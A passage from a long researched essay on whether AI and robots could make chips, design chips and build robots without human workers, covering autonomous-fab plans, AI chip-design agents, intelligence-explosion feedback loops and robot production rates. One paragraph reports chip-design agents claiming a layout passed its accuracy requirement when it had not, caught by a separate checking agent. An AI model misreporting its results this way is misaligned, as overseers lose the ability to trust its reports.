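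Cotra wants to map what people and robots do at each step of the whole chain, and to track how the number of people changes. She guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to keep them running, which is easy to believe given how many suppliers are behind a single kind of machine.

### What "autonomous" covers

In their own statements, chip companies promise much less than press reports, which can give the impression that all of these people will soon be unnecessary. For example, Asia Times' *Samsung to build all-AI, no-human chip factories* repeated South Korean reports that Samsung, the largest maker of memory chips, was planning a fab that "operates without human labor" by 2030.

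Samsung (2026) announced on 1 March that it would turn all its manufacturing, which includes much besides chips, into "AI-Driven Factories" by 2030. AI programs will manage quality, production and logistics, and help plan maintenance and repairs. The company is also gradually bringing in robots, some of them humanoid, to operate production lines, carry materials and assemble products. Samsung also promises better workplace safety, which suggests that people will still work in these factories.

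Later that month, a Samsung executive described the chip business in more detail at the annual conference of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. According to Samsung (2026), AI detects alarms, looks for their causes and recommends what to check, and the company is still working towards an autonomous factory. Samsung also showed a video in which a wheeled robot brings parts to a faulty machine and a humanoid robot takes them and inspects the machine. The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Announces 'Autonomous Fab' with Humanoids* (2026) calls the video a roadmap, so the humanoid repair worker is still only planned. The article also reports Samsung's figure that production now recovers from faults in about a third of the time it used to take.

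SK hynix, another South Korean maker of memory chips, announced at the same conference that it would have an autonomous fab by 2030. Its head of digital transformation, Doh Seung-yong, explained that demand for AI chips is rising faster than the company can build fabs, so the existing ones have to produce more, as The Korea Times' *SK hynix set to build autonomous chip plant by 2030* (2026) reports. The plan has three parts, which The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix to Build 'Autonomous Fab' by 2030* (2026) sets out:

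- "Operational AI" draws on engineers' judgement and helps with decisions. Doh said it had already cut the time for maintenance and defect analysis by more than half.
- "Physical AI" covers robots with cameras, self-driving carts and cleverer ceiling carriers. It is meant to extend automation to areas that still depend heavily on people.
- A "digital twin", a detailed simulation of the fab, lets the company try out changes without stopping production.

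Digital twins are the most advanced of these projects. *SK Telecom puts SK hynix fabs into an NVIDIA Omniverse twin* (Buntz, 2026) reports that SK hynix will bring its twin into use in stages, and that Samsung and TSMC have similar ones. NVIDIA described Samsung's as "a significant step toward a fully autonomous fab", and SK hynix (2026) called its own "a foundation for autonomous fab operations". A simulation can show where robots will get in one another's way, but it can't do physical maintenance such as replacing a worn seal.

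In these statements, "autonomous" mostly means that software makes more of the decisions and robots do more of the carrying and inspecting. If the plans succeed, a fab in 2030 will need fewer people for each wafer it makes. Repeatedly halving maintenance hours would save a company a lot of money, but even after ten halvings, people would still do about one hour of maintenance for every thousand they did before. The plans also cover only the inside of the fab, not construction crews, ASML's suppliers or the gas plant.

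The Samsung engineer doubts that humanoid robots will take over the repairs soon. Confusing two nearly identical seals can cause enormous losses, so a fab would want months of tests before trusting a robot. Training a human technician takes eight to ten weeks for simple work and two years for a full qualification. The risk of mistakes is a good reason to keep hiring people while they are available, but it doesn't show that robots could never do the work. Fabs already have trouble finding enough technicians, and the engineer cites a forecast by the American chip industry's trade association that 39 per cent of technician jobs may be vacant by 2030.

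### If the workers vanished

Much of the repair and tuning depends on tacit knowledge. In a debate with Cotra, published in the magazine *Asterisk* in June 2026, Lee guessed that restarting the fabs without their workers might take decades. Clara Collier, who chaired the debate, suggested that someone would soon solve the problem because of the money to be made by automating TSMC's fabs.

Lee thought that replacing the workers would save several thousand salaries, but he doubted that the fabs would run much faster, because he assumed that machines already did most of the routine work. Cotra replied that the profit would come mainly from having more fabs, since AI companies want more chips than TSMC can make. Lee agreed that more fabs would be profitable, but wondered what was limiting their number. If the limit is unwritten expertise rather than a shortage of workers, robots alone will not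 help much.

TSMC has twice tried to move its expertise to the United States. In 1996 it founded WaferTech, a fab in Washington State, with three of its customers. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, later called the project a dream that had turned into a nightmare. Patel and colleagues report that nearly every cost was higher than planned and that TSMC took four years to get operations under control. Even then, profit margins on identical products were 20 to 25 per cent lower than in Taiwan.

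TSMC also had a bad start in Arizona. Fortune's *TSMC's Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan* (2024) reports that the company could not find enough skilled people to install the equipment, and put off full production from 2024 to 2025. But by October 2024 the early yield was about four percentage points higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan. The site made a profit of $514 million in 2025, its first full year of mass production, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Arizona project proceeds well but faces water, labor challenges* (2026). In July 2026 Huang said the yields were "as good as" those of the main fab in Taiwan.

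Arizona's high early yield is less impressive than it sounds, because small chips are more likely to be free of defects. If a wafer had an average of one fatal speck of dust per ten square centimetres, scattered at random, about 90 per cent of 100-square-millimetre chips would have no specks, compared with about 45 per cent of 800-square-millimetre chips. Patel and colleagues point out that Arizona's first products were mostly of the smaller size, while a fab in Taiwan was making Nvidia's largest chips.

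They also note that TSMC had been using the same process in Taiwan for more than two years, so its engineers had found the right settings before anyone in Arizona needed them. TSMC also brought over contractors who had built its fabs in Taiwan. Arizona shows that a company can move this knowledge overseas in a few years if the people who have it help. This is good evidence against the idea that only Taiwan can make such chips, but it doesn't test Lee's scenario, in which nobody is left to help.

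Huang's account of newer processes supports Lee more directly. TSMC starts these processes in Taiwan because its researchers and fab staff have to work very closely together, and it considers moving a process abroad only once it is stable. Patel and colleagues also think rebuilding advanced chipmaking from scratch would take decades, though this is their judgement rather than a calculated estimate.

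Cotra answered Lee that AI would learn from the workers and work out the rest by experiment. Companies have already begun training AI on what their workers know. SK hynix's system draws on the judgement of its engineers. ASML has chatbots that search its collected knowledge, and is developing AI agents that trace faults to their causes. According to Vlek, researchers in Groningen are working on ways to turn what an ASML engineer knows only from experience into exact specifications. It is hard to tell how much of the unwritten knowledge these projects will capture, and ASML's remark about human expertise suggests that much remains to be captured. But the companies have a strong motive to continue, since their experts eventually retire.

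ASML's oldest machines show that people can recover knowledge after it has started to disappear. ASML introduced its PAS 5500 lithography machines in the early 1990s, and nearly all of them still work. Some knowledge of them was lost as experienced engineers retired, and suppliers stopped making some parts. About ten years ago, ASML started a programme to keep the machines running until at least 2035. Its engineers recover old documents, take parts apart to learn how they work, redesign the electronics and test the results. They have working machines to study and colleagues who understand lithography, so their job is much easier than it would be with textbooks alone.

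Learning by experiment would also be slow, even for a very intelligent AI. If a wafer takes three months to get through the fab, twelve successive rounds of trial and correction take three years. An AI could try many settings at once on different wafers and test a few steps separately without waiting for a finished chip, so the total might be much shorter than Lee's decades. But it would also have to learn by experiment at thousands of suppliers, and a fab cannot run experiments while it waits for usable gas or spare parts.

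Cotra's expectation that AI will learn from the workers seems the stronger of her two answers because it doesn't require a long shutdown, though the workers must be there while the AI learns. If the machines lost their people today, they would be in roughly the position Lee describes. In ten years, their position would depend on how much companies had recorded by then and whether robots could physically do the repairs, in addition to knowing how.

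### Older chips as a fallback

Machines without people to help them might do better with simpler chips. Wong and Plummer (2023) explain that AI accelerators need the most advanced chips, while many parts of the economy run on "mature" ones, often defined as those made with processes at 28 or 40 nanometres and above. Fabs can make mature chips without EUV machines, which are the hardest machines to build. The PAS 5500 lithography machine has worked for 30 years, so it is less fragile than the newest kind. ASML says that such machines produce about two-thirds of the components in devices like the latest smartphones.

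Simpler chips would still need people. The PAS 5500 has outlasted some of its suppliers and many of the engineers who understood it, and it keeps working because ASML's current staff redesign its parts. WaferTech also struggled for four years in the 1990s, when the most advanced chips were far simpler than today's mature ones. Older processes would involve fewer difficult steps and rare suppliers, but they would still need mines, chemical plants, repair crews and builders.

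The loss of computing power would be large. According to IEEE Spectrum, training GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took the equivalent of 5 billion billion operations a second for a whole day. Nvidia's Tesla M40, a 28-nanometre chip from 2015, could do about 7 trillion operations a second. Ten thousand M40s at full speed would have needed about 71 days to train GPT-3, while 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, from 2022, would need about half a day. The M40s would also use about 50 times as much electricity for the same work.

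Smaller features account for only part of this gap. The H100 also has circuits made specially for AI and saves work by using less precise arithmetic. Engineers can do both at 28 nanometres, as Google did with its first AI chip. A well-designed chip with larger features could therefore close some of the gap, but probably not most of it for training large models, which also requires moving a great deal of data to and from memory.

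Replacing one H100 with about 140 M40s means making, packaging, connecting and powering all of them. Each fab might need fewer specialists, but the industry would need many more fabs and power stations to do the same computing, and so more construction and repairs. Older chips would be most useful in machines that need little computing, such as motor or pump controls. They could keep a power station working long after the last EUV machine had broken down, but the AI running the station would have to be much smaller or much slower.

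## Can AI design better chips without human engineers?

A chip factory makes whatever circuit its customer's design file describes. Engineers produce that file almost entirely on computers, so AI could take over chip design without any robots. AI already does much of this work. AI agents have taken small circuits from a written specification to a finished layout without human help. On large commercial chips, people still choose the overall architecture, and AI does a growing share of the rest.

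### From specification to fab

Chip design has five main steps.

| Step | What happens | Who does it in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Architects decide what the chip must do, how fast, and with how much power and area | Mostly people, with AI comparing options |
| Logic description | Engineers describe the circuits in a language such as Verilog, which looks like program code | AI alone on small processors, under supervision on commercial chips |
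| Verification | Engineers simulate the logic and check that it does what the specification requires | AI writes and runs tests, but people decide what counts as a pass |
| Physical layout | Software gives every component and wire an exact position, then checks the timing and the fab's rules | AI alone on small designs, using standard layout software; under supervision on commercial chips |
| Release to the fab ("tape-out") | The customer sends the final file, and the fab makes its lithography masks from it | People |

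*Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) puts the cost of bringing a new leading-edge chip design to market at well over $400 million. The work takes hundreds of engineers 18 to 36 months. Verification often accounts for more than half of the spending, because a single tape-out can cost tens of millions of dollars and nobody can patch a wiring mistake in finished silicon. The design steps also affect each other. If the layout makes a signal arrive too late, engineers may have to change the logic and verify it again.

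Specifications are hard to hand over to AI because somebody has to know what the chip is for. *QiMeng*, a 2025 project on fully automated processor design, found that experts must do significant work to turn an informal request into a formal specification. Similarly, when Krishna and colleagues left out a limit on the average number of clock ticks per instruction, their agent sometimes designed a much slower processor.

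### The dispute over Google's layout method

Google's best-known early work on AI chip design, published in *Nature* in 2021, dealt with only part of the layout step, the placement of a chip's large blocks, such as memories. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a score. The program put the blocks on a grid one at a time. Other software then positioned the smaller components, and the program received a score based on wire length and crowding. Google's researchers reported that in under six hours it produced layouts as good as or better than those of human engineers in power use, speed and area.

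Critics questioned whether the method was better than older ones, especially simulated annealing. An annealing program makes random changes to a layout and at first accepts some that make it worse, to avoid getting stuck on a mediocre solution. Other Google researchers concluded in a 2022 study that annealing did better. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar conclusion, along with the *Nature* team's response. The team objected that Cheng and colleagues had skipped an important stage of training, used too little computing power, possibly stopped too early, and tested the method on outdated manufacturing processes.

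Cheng and colleagues then repeated the comparison using Google's own pre-trained model and twice the suggested number of training rounds, and added tests for 7-nanometre chips. Annealing and human experts still produced better layouts, with much less computing. The new comparison addresses most of the objections, though the group still collected training data with half as many parallel jobs as Google had used. They argue that this made training slower but no worse.

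Google also argues that the method works in practice. In 2024 it said it had used the method, now called AlphaChip, in three generations of its AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*. Data Center Dynamics reported that the chip company MediaTek was adopting it too, and that Google said an investigation by *Nature* had found entirely in its favour. But when Communications of the ACM asked Google for AlphaChip performance benchmarks, Google did not provide them. The method is good enough for commercial chips, but the public evidence doesn't show that it beats older methods. In any case, it only arranged circuits that people had designed.

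### AlphaEvolve's circuit

AlphaEvolve, another Google system, changes the circuits themselves. A language model proposes changes to a piece of code, an automatic test scores them, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. Google DeepMind (2025) announced in May that AlphaEvolve had removed unnecessary bits from a circuit that multiplies matrices, the main operation in AI models. Google put the change into an upcoming version of its Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), the AI chip it uses in its data centres.

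People supplied the working circuit and the rest of the chip, and TPU designers checked the change. The change was modest, since Google's standard design software independently found the same saving at a later step. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the next TPUs. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, said that one of its circuits was "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went directly into the silicon. So AI has improved small parts of full-sized commercial chips, but hundreds of people had worked on those designs.

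### Agents that go from specification to layout

By 2025 researchers were using AI agents for most of the design process. *ASIC-Agent* (2025) used separate agents for verification and physical layout under a main agent. In March 2026 Krishna and colleagues at the start-up Verkor gave their agent a 219-word list of requirements for a simple processor. Within twelve hours it produced several finished layouts.

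The agent first wrote a design proposal and reviewed it. It then wrote the logic and ran the same test programs on its own processor and on a trusted simulator. Whenever the results differed, it looked for the cause. In one case, it found that its processor was carrying out an instruction it should have discarded after a jump to another part of the program. Finally, the agent laid out different versions of the processor to find the fastest.

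Each layout of the processor, VerCore, is a square with sides of 70 micrometres, roughly the width of a human hair, and more than 160,000 would fit on an 800-square-millimetre chip. VerCore runs at 1.48 gigahertz, a little below the 1.6 that Verkor had asked for, and is about as fast as a low-end Intel processor from 2011. Kundu notes in *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* that nobody had manufactured it. The agent had tested it only in simulation, and used an academic design kit that imitates a 7-nanometre process. People supplied the requirements, simulator, manuals and layout software.

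The agent made some mistakes that an experienced engineer would not. It once reasoned that cutting the number of dependent lines of code would shorten the path a signal has to travel. That might make sense for a program that runs line by line, but Verilog describes circuits that all work at the same time. The agent corrected itself after it received the timing results. Krishna and colleagues, whose company sells such a system, conclude that experienced architects will still have to guide these systems. They also expect a team with these tools to finish the most complex designs in three to six months.

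*From Seed to BLOOM* (Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes work on a much larger design, a processor core that people at Berkeley had been developing for more than ten years. With its cache and connections, the core takes up 4.75 square millimetres in a 16-nanometre process. In less than a month, AI agents made it 2.34 times as fast on a standard set of programs. The new version completes 85 per cent more instructions per clock tick and has a 27 per cent faster clock, but takes up a third more area. It has run only in simulation, and the clock speed and area are estimates from design software.

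People took no part in the individual rounds of design, but they supplied the original core and the tests, and spent many months developing the program that organised the agents. They also had to notice that the agents' goal was wrong and change it halfway through. At first the agents tried to maximise the number of instructions per tick, but one of their designs needed a clock 2.5 times slower, which cancelled the gain. After about 300 hours, the team told the agents to aim for actual speed instead. The agents were very good at reaching a goal and finding faults, but they took their techniques from published research.

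Yoshioka (2026), in *The Era of Vibe Tapeout*, tested agents on an analogue circuit that converts a voltage into a number about five million times a second. Analogue circuits handle continuously varying signals and are very sensitive to the exact placement of their parts. One agent, working from a simplified version of an earlier design by Yoshioka, finished in 19 hours without extra help. Its circuit covers 0.036 square millimetres.

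A second agent had only the specification. Its layout was almost three times as large and narrowly missed the required accuracy, even after four pieces of advice from Yoshioka and help from a stronger AI model. A third agent, which also had to follow a set design procedure, succeeded in 27 hours with a layout of 0.055 square millimetres. All three received the same general comments and checkpoints. Yoshioka tested the circuits in simulations that left out electrical noise and random differences between components, and did not have them manufactured.

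The agents sometimes reported that a design had passed when it hadn't. In one case, a mistake in how they used the software made a layout appear to meet the accuracy requirement comfortably when it fell short. A separate supervising agent, which recalculated the results from the raw data, helped find the mistake. This suggests AI can do part of the checking too, as long as the checker doesn't rely on the designer's own report. Yoshioka still decided what the circuit had to achieve.

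Test scores also depend heavily on how difficult the test is. In January 2026 the best system on *ChipBench* (2026), which includes debugging, passed 37 per cent of the tasks, compared with 95 per cent on an older test. The 37 per cent figure is out of date because the models have improved, but the gap is a good reason not to judge design ability by easy tests.

### Chips for running AI

The start-up Architect Labs used AI to design Redwood, a chip for running AI models in robots and drones. Two human architects wrote the specification, and the company's AI wrote and verified all the logic and produced the basic software in under two weeks. Redwood works, but only on an FPGA, a ready-made chip whose circuits can be rearranged after manufacture. According to Tom's Hardware, Architect Labs had not yet sent the final design to be manufactured as its own chip. The company's claim that Redwood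 does 3.4 times as much work per watt as an Nvidia product is therefore a projection for a future Samsung-made version.

Redwood has already helped to improve itself in a limited way. *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款！*, a Chinese news report from 华尔街见闻, describes how an AI model running on the Redwood accelerator found improvements to the accelerator's own timing and software.

*From Prompts to Silicon* (2026) describes eleven chip designs, written with help from AI, that the organisers of a student competition submitted for fabrication. Two were by students, and mentors and professional engineers finished the other nine. Two of the circuits it describes, one for communication and one for encryption, measure 0.037 and 0.149 square millimetres. The paper explicitly denies that an AI designed a correct chip by itself, because students directed the AI and conventional software determined whether each revision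 was acceptable.

OpenAI's Jalapeño is the best example of a large, working chip that AI helped to design. TSMC makes it with a 3-nanometre process, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*, and it is about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure. OpenAI's engineers worked on it with the chip company Broadcom. Tom's Hardware reports that AI improved one type of multiplier by 56 per cent over a human design and made the matrix-multiplication units 10 per cent smaller. OpenAI has not claimed that AI invented the architecture.

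OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) credits AI with helping the team get from initial design to tape-out in nine months. Designing such a chip from scratch usually takes one and a half to two years. But the nine-month figure excludes some early work, and Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) count about 16 months from the hiring of the first team. Broadcom also saves time by reusing circuits from earlier chips. AI probably made the project faster, but these figures don't show by how much.

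### Better designs and better processes

All these projects improved designs for existing manufacturing processes or for imitations of them. Before anyone can design a chip for a new process, the fab's engineers have to make test wafers, measure the transistors, and record the results in a design kit, which describes how the components behave and which shapes the fab can make. An AI that designs chips relies on these measurements.

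The Berkeley work shows that a chip design may lose some of its speed advantage if the agents lack data on the process used to make it. Fabs share the details of modern processes only under confidentiality agreements, so Cui and colleagues could not show them to AI models run by outside companies. The agents worked with public data for an old 130-nanometre process instead. When the researchers evaluated the finished core for a commercial 16-nanometre process, its slowest signal path was 14 per cent longer than in the original. If the gain in instructions per tick stayed the same, the core would be only about 1.6 times as fast as the original on that process, instead of 2.34 times.

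This obstacle is mainly legal. A company with permission to use the data could run an AI model on its own computers. Yoshioka tried this with a commercial 65-nanometre process, and the better of two models passed five of six design tasks, failing only the one that required working out the cause of a fault from its symptoms.

Research on new processes also requires physical work. Simulations can't replace trials on real wafers, for the reasons the Samsung engineer gave about yield, and somebody has to build any new machines the process needs. Better simulations could still reduce the number of experiments, and AI can speed up the calculations. The start-up Substrate has used AlphaEvolve to make its lithography simulations several times faster.

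### Three feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops through which better AI could lead to still better AI. In the software loop, AI improves the programs and training methods used to build AI. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more fabs and more chips, starting with mining the raw materials.

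| Loop | Main delay | Odds that it accelerates by itself | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | About 50% | About a trillion-fold |
| Chip technology | Months to bring new technology into fabs, and many more to make enough chips | About 65% | About a million-fold |
| Chip production | Years to build new fabs | About 80% | About 100,000-fold with energy collected on Earth |

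The last column measures "effective compute", in which halving the computing a program needs counts the same as doubling the power of the computers. Davidson and colleagues describe these numbers as very rough. The odds apply only if AI has already automated all the relevant work, and they don't account for regulation or war.

The delays for chips vary a lot within each loop. A fab can start making a new design within weeks, but making as many of the new chips as there were old ones might take about a year. An improvement to ASML's machines takes longer, because workers have to build the new machines and install them in fabs. New materials can take longer still.

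Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate software first, then chip technology, then chip production. They put software first because AI companies can easily record their own programmers' work and test new software quickly. Chip research is more varied, depends on skills that experts pass on to apprentices, and often needs a physical experiment to test an idea. Chip production also needs capable robots. The results so far fit this order, since AI can design a small processor in a day but nobody has a fab that runs without people.

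### Would the loops accelerate?

A loop can be useful even if it doesn't keep speeding up. AI might double the pace of research once, then progress might slow again as further discoveries become harder. Davidson and colleagues therefore ask whether doubling the inputs to a loop more than doubles its output.

For example, suppose that AI systems have done 100 units of research in total and now do 100 units a year. They need a year to double the total. If that makes them 2.3 times as productive, they will do 230 units a year, and the next doubling, which takes 200 units, will need about ten and a half months. The one after that will be quicker still. But if the first doubling makes them only 1.74 times as productive, the next will take almost 14 months, and progress will keep slowing down. If their productivity exactly doubles, every doubling will take a year. (The example ignores any gains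 during each doubling.)

The two cases correspond to 1.2 and 0.8 doublings of output for each doubling of input. For software, the research group Epoch AI estimated between 0.8 and 3.5 across several areas of AI. Davidson and another researcher later allowed for more kinds of progress and estimated 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Both ranges include values above and below one, so the evidence can't settle whether the software loop would accelerate, and odds of about 50 per cent seem reasonable.

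The figure for chip technology looks much higher. Historically, each doubling of research inputs has led to about five doublings of computing power per dollar. But those inputs included laboratories and equipment as well as researchers' thinking, and the loop automates only the last of these. Progress will also get harder as chips approach physical limits. Davidson and colleagues expect the figure to stay above one after both adjustments, but they don't calculate how far it would fall, so the 65 per cent is largely a judgement.

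Testing a chip design can be slow even without physical experiments. In the later stage of the Berkeley project, each round took 41 hours, most of it spent simulating the design and estimating its timing. An AI that thought ten times as fast would still have had to wait for the results. Faster computers would help, and the agents could test more designs at once, but it is harder to speed up a fab that needs three months to process a wafer.

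For chip production, the case is mostly theoretical. If robots can build everything that chip production needs, including more robots, then doubling the number of robots doubles output. If the robots also improve, output more than doubles. Scarce materials could reduce this gain, though in the past new technology has more than made up for shortages.

The 80 per cent therefore depends on the very large assumption that the industry has already automated every job. It isn't a forecast that anyone will build such an industry. A single part that the robots can't make, like the electronics in Feynman's starter packs, would prevent the doubling.

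### Better machines that people still build

If AI automates the loops in the expected order, machines could improve their own software and chip designs for years while people still ran the fabs. Davidson and colleagues think the first two loops together have about a 75 per cent chance of accelerating, and neither requires robots. Machines would then be redesigning themselves, which can replace premise 5 of the original argument, while premises 1, 2 and 4 would still be false.

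More efficient software would also let more AI programs run on the same chips, as Cotra suggested, but the supply of chips would still depend on human workers. Even an excellent new design could not be produced until a fab had capacity for it.

AI might still need human workers for only a short time. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find fairly plausible, software improves at least a million-fold, much of it within months, and the resulting AI finds much faster ways to build chips and fabs. In another, software improves about a thousand-fold and then levels off, and further progress waits for slow industrial growth. Better AI would certainly help engineers design robots and plan factories, but it could replace the human workforce only once robots could do the physical work.

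## Can robots build, run and repair robots?

In January 1981 the Japanese company Fanuc opened a $38 million factory near Lake Yamanaka in which robots made robots. Nobody was in the factory during one or two of the three daily shifts. Freitas and Merkle report that Fanuc expected 100 supervisory staff to produce about $70 million worth of robots and other equipment in the first year. Within five years, it expected 200 people, helped by some of the factory's own robots, to produce $300 million worth a year. An ordinary machine factory would have needed more than ten times as many people for that output.

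The staffing figures were plans, and the factory was unprofitable. Fanuc eventually closed it, then tried again with a new plant in April 1998. A two-armed robot there assembles smaller robots, using a 3D camera and six force sensors to correct for slightly misplaced parts. By 2003, robots at a Fanuc factory near Mount Fuji were building about 50 robots a day and could run unsupervised for up to a month, according to New Atlas' *Xiaomi's self-optimizing autonomous factory will make 10M+ phones a year*.

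Freitas and Merkle call the robots in the 1998 plant effectively self-replicating, "given parts". The parts serve the same purpose as von Neumann's reservoir, so the robots copy themselves only in the sense that they do the final assembly.

People still had work to do in other automated factories of the time. At an IBM keyboard factory in Texas, nobody touched the product, but engineers and technicians looked after the machines, and drivers brought materials to the door. Haas Automation, an American machine-tool maker, ran the second shift of its machine shop almost unattended but assembled its machines during a single shift. In a British machine shop, an operator set up the machines at six in the evening, checked them at nine and left them alone until morning. Across the industry, people still did most of the wiring and sensor fitting by hand. Engineers also had to develop and debug most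 robotic assembly processes separately for each product, so even a month of unsupervised production depended on work that people had done beforehand.

### A "dark" phone factory

A factory without people can run in the dark, so journalists call highly automated plants "dark factories". The Chinese company Xiaomi runs one of the best known, a phone factory on the outskirts of Beijing. It has 11 production lines and makes about one phone every three seconds, or more than 10 million a year.

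New Atlas describes the factory as 100 per cent automated, but Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun, claimed only that "100% of the key processes are automated", and he did not list those processes. The company's video shows a few people in gowns and caps in a control room. The percentage also covers only the production lines, not the work of the people who build and install the machines, make the phones' chips or mine the materials.

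Xiaomi also claims that its software can diagnose equipment problems and improve the production process, letting the factory "evolve by itself". This may be a limited kind of self-improvement, but it isn't Darwinian evolution, because the factory makes phones rather than more factories. As in the chip fabs, a person or machine still has to replace broken parts.

### Humanoids that help to make humanoids

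The Chinese company UBTech opened a factory in Liuzhou on 12 September 2026 that both makes and uses humanoids, robots with a roughly human shape. Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) reports that they stack, unstack, load and transport goods alongside human operators. Robot arms and self-driving carts do other jobs. Khaama Press' *China Opens Smart Factory Where Humanoid Robots Build Other Robots* adds that robots with cameras and touch sensors pick up and install small components. Neither report gives the number of human staff, so they don't show whether the factory needs fewer people per robot than Fanuc's did.

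UBTech plans to make more than 10,000 humanoids a year in Liuzhou, one every ten minutes. At that rate, 10,000 robots would take about 1,700 hours, which is less than one ordinary shift a day, so either the line will be idle most of the time or ten minutes is its top speed rather than its average. UBTech sold 16,123 humanoids in the first half of 2026, but only 921 of them were full-size.

The factory also depends heavily on suppliers. Rzeczpospolita's *Roboty tworzą roboty. W Chinach ruszyła pierwsza taka fabryka na świecie* reports that a UBTech vice president, Pang Jianxin, credits China's success in robotics to local companies that mass-produce gears, sensors and actuators (the motorised units that move a robot's joints). Another Chinese company, Leju, has a line in Foshan that can make a humanoid every 30 minutes. People's Daily Online's *Automated humanoids production line in place*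 says that 92 per cent of the line's "key processes" are automated, a figure with the same weakness as Xiaomi's.

The California start-up Figure raised its production rate from one humanoid robot a day to one an hour in under 120 days. By spring 2026 it had delivered more than 350 of its third model, Figure 03, and by October the total was at least 1,000, according to TechRadar's *Unitree says its 'self-evolving robots' are the next big leap for humanoids* (2026). One robot an hour, day and night, would be about 8,800 a year. Figure has said its first line will be able to make up to 12,000 a year, and it aims to make 100,000 over four years.

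Figure's factory has more than 150 workstations. Just over 80 per cent of the robots passed inspection at the end of the line on the first try. Figure doesn't say how many people work there or claim that its robots do the assembly.

Tesla is further behind in output but has the largest target. In October 2026 it began making its Optimus humanoid in a former car factory in Fremont, California. ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026) quotes the company calling these its first production-quality robots, and Tesla Mag's *Optimus* notes that Tesla has not disclosed how many it has made. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, wants to reach 20,000 a week, or about a million a year, by the end of 2027.

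At Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December, Musk said mass production would start in the last quarter of 2027. According to Infobae's *Elon Musk quiere que Tesla fabrique un Cybercab cada 10 segundos* (2026), he warned that the robots must run for long periods without technicians nearby and their hands must repeat delicate tasks reliably. Tesla designed almost every component from scratch, so it has to make them itself or help suppliers work out how to make them.

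TechRadar reports that Unitree, a Chinese maker of humanoids and robot dogs, is developing a system in which AI writes the robots' code and simulations, while people still assess the results and give feedback. Even if the system works, people will still have to make the robots.

So far, humanoids in the factories that make them mostly carry things and load machines, though they also do some assembly at UBTech. This work is useful, but it is a small part of what premise 2 requires.

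### How many robots can factories make?

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimated world production for the research group Epoch AI.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of annual output |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | About 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | About 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | About 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | About 33 million | About 3.5 years |
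| Drones | About 16 million | About 2.7 years |

The average doubling time is about three years. The number of humanoids is doubling much faster, but Denain and Rivière don't expect that trend to be reliable, because it started from a few hundred machines and most buyers want them for research or marketing. The figures also depend on which robots are counted. UBTech's sales for half of 2026 roughly equal the worldwide estimate for all of 2025, but few of the robots it sold were big enough to take over a factory worker's job.

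If robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, demand for them would soar. To estimate how quickly factories might respond, Denain and Rivière looked at wartime production. American output of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor rose to 1.4 to 2.2 times its previous level. A similar increase would shorten the doubling time for robot arms, wheeled robots and drones to between 10 and 16 months.

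The supply of parts limits how far humanoid production could grow at first. The scarcest part is the high-precision reducer, a gearbox between a motor and a joint. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force. The reducer lowers the speed and raises the force, so a small motor can lift a heavy leg. With a ratio of 100 to one, for example, a motor turning 3,000 times a minute moves the joint at 30 turns a minute, with nearly 100 times the force if little is lost to friction.

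A humanoid typically has 20 to 40 reducers of several types. One type, the precision planetary reducer, bears the load in joints such as the thighs, and the world makes about 3 million of them a year. A fairly simple humanoid needs six, so current output would supply 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times the number made in 2025. The supply of a second type, common in elbows, would limit production to the same number. Both calculations assume that humanoid makers get every reducer, leaving none for existing customers.

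The estimate also depends on the robot's design. Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, and Denain and Rivière think such hands could triple the number of reducers per robot. 克雷西 (2026), in *特斯拉机器人明年交付，目标年产百万台*, estimates that a million Optimus robots would need 14 million strain wave reducers, a compact type, and says this is six times what the world makes. That implies world output of little more than 2 million, while Denain and Rivière estimate 12 million. These figures can't both be right, but under either one, Tesla's target would require more strain wave reducers than the world now produces.

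The limit should rise, because reducers are far easier to make than chips. They require accuracy in micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) rather than nanometres, and can be made without a cleanroom. Denain and Rivière consider it reasonable to expect at least four times today's output by 2030, and plausible to expect 10 to 30 times if demand surges. If the surge came at the end of 2027, they think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

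All these estimates assume that people run the factories. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 workers to build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 to operate them. These numbers may be too low. Agility Robotics, an American company, plans a staff of 500 for a humanoid factory of 70,000 square feet. The same ratio of staff to floor space would mean nearly 800,000 workers, although larger factories would probably be more efficient. Capable robots could eventually do much of this work, which would also speed up production, but Denain and Rivière mostly leave that possibility out.

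### How reliably do robots work?

Demonstrations give a poor idea of what robots can do, because a company can rehearse one task in one room and publish the best attempt. Rivière and Denain (2026) therefore collected success rates and test conditions in *Where Autonomy Works*. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up* (2026) and Genbeta's *Brett Adcock, CEO de Figure AI y joven gurú de la IA* give more recent results.

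| Task and company | Conditions | Result |
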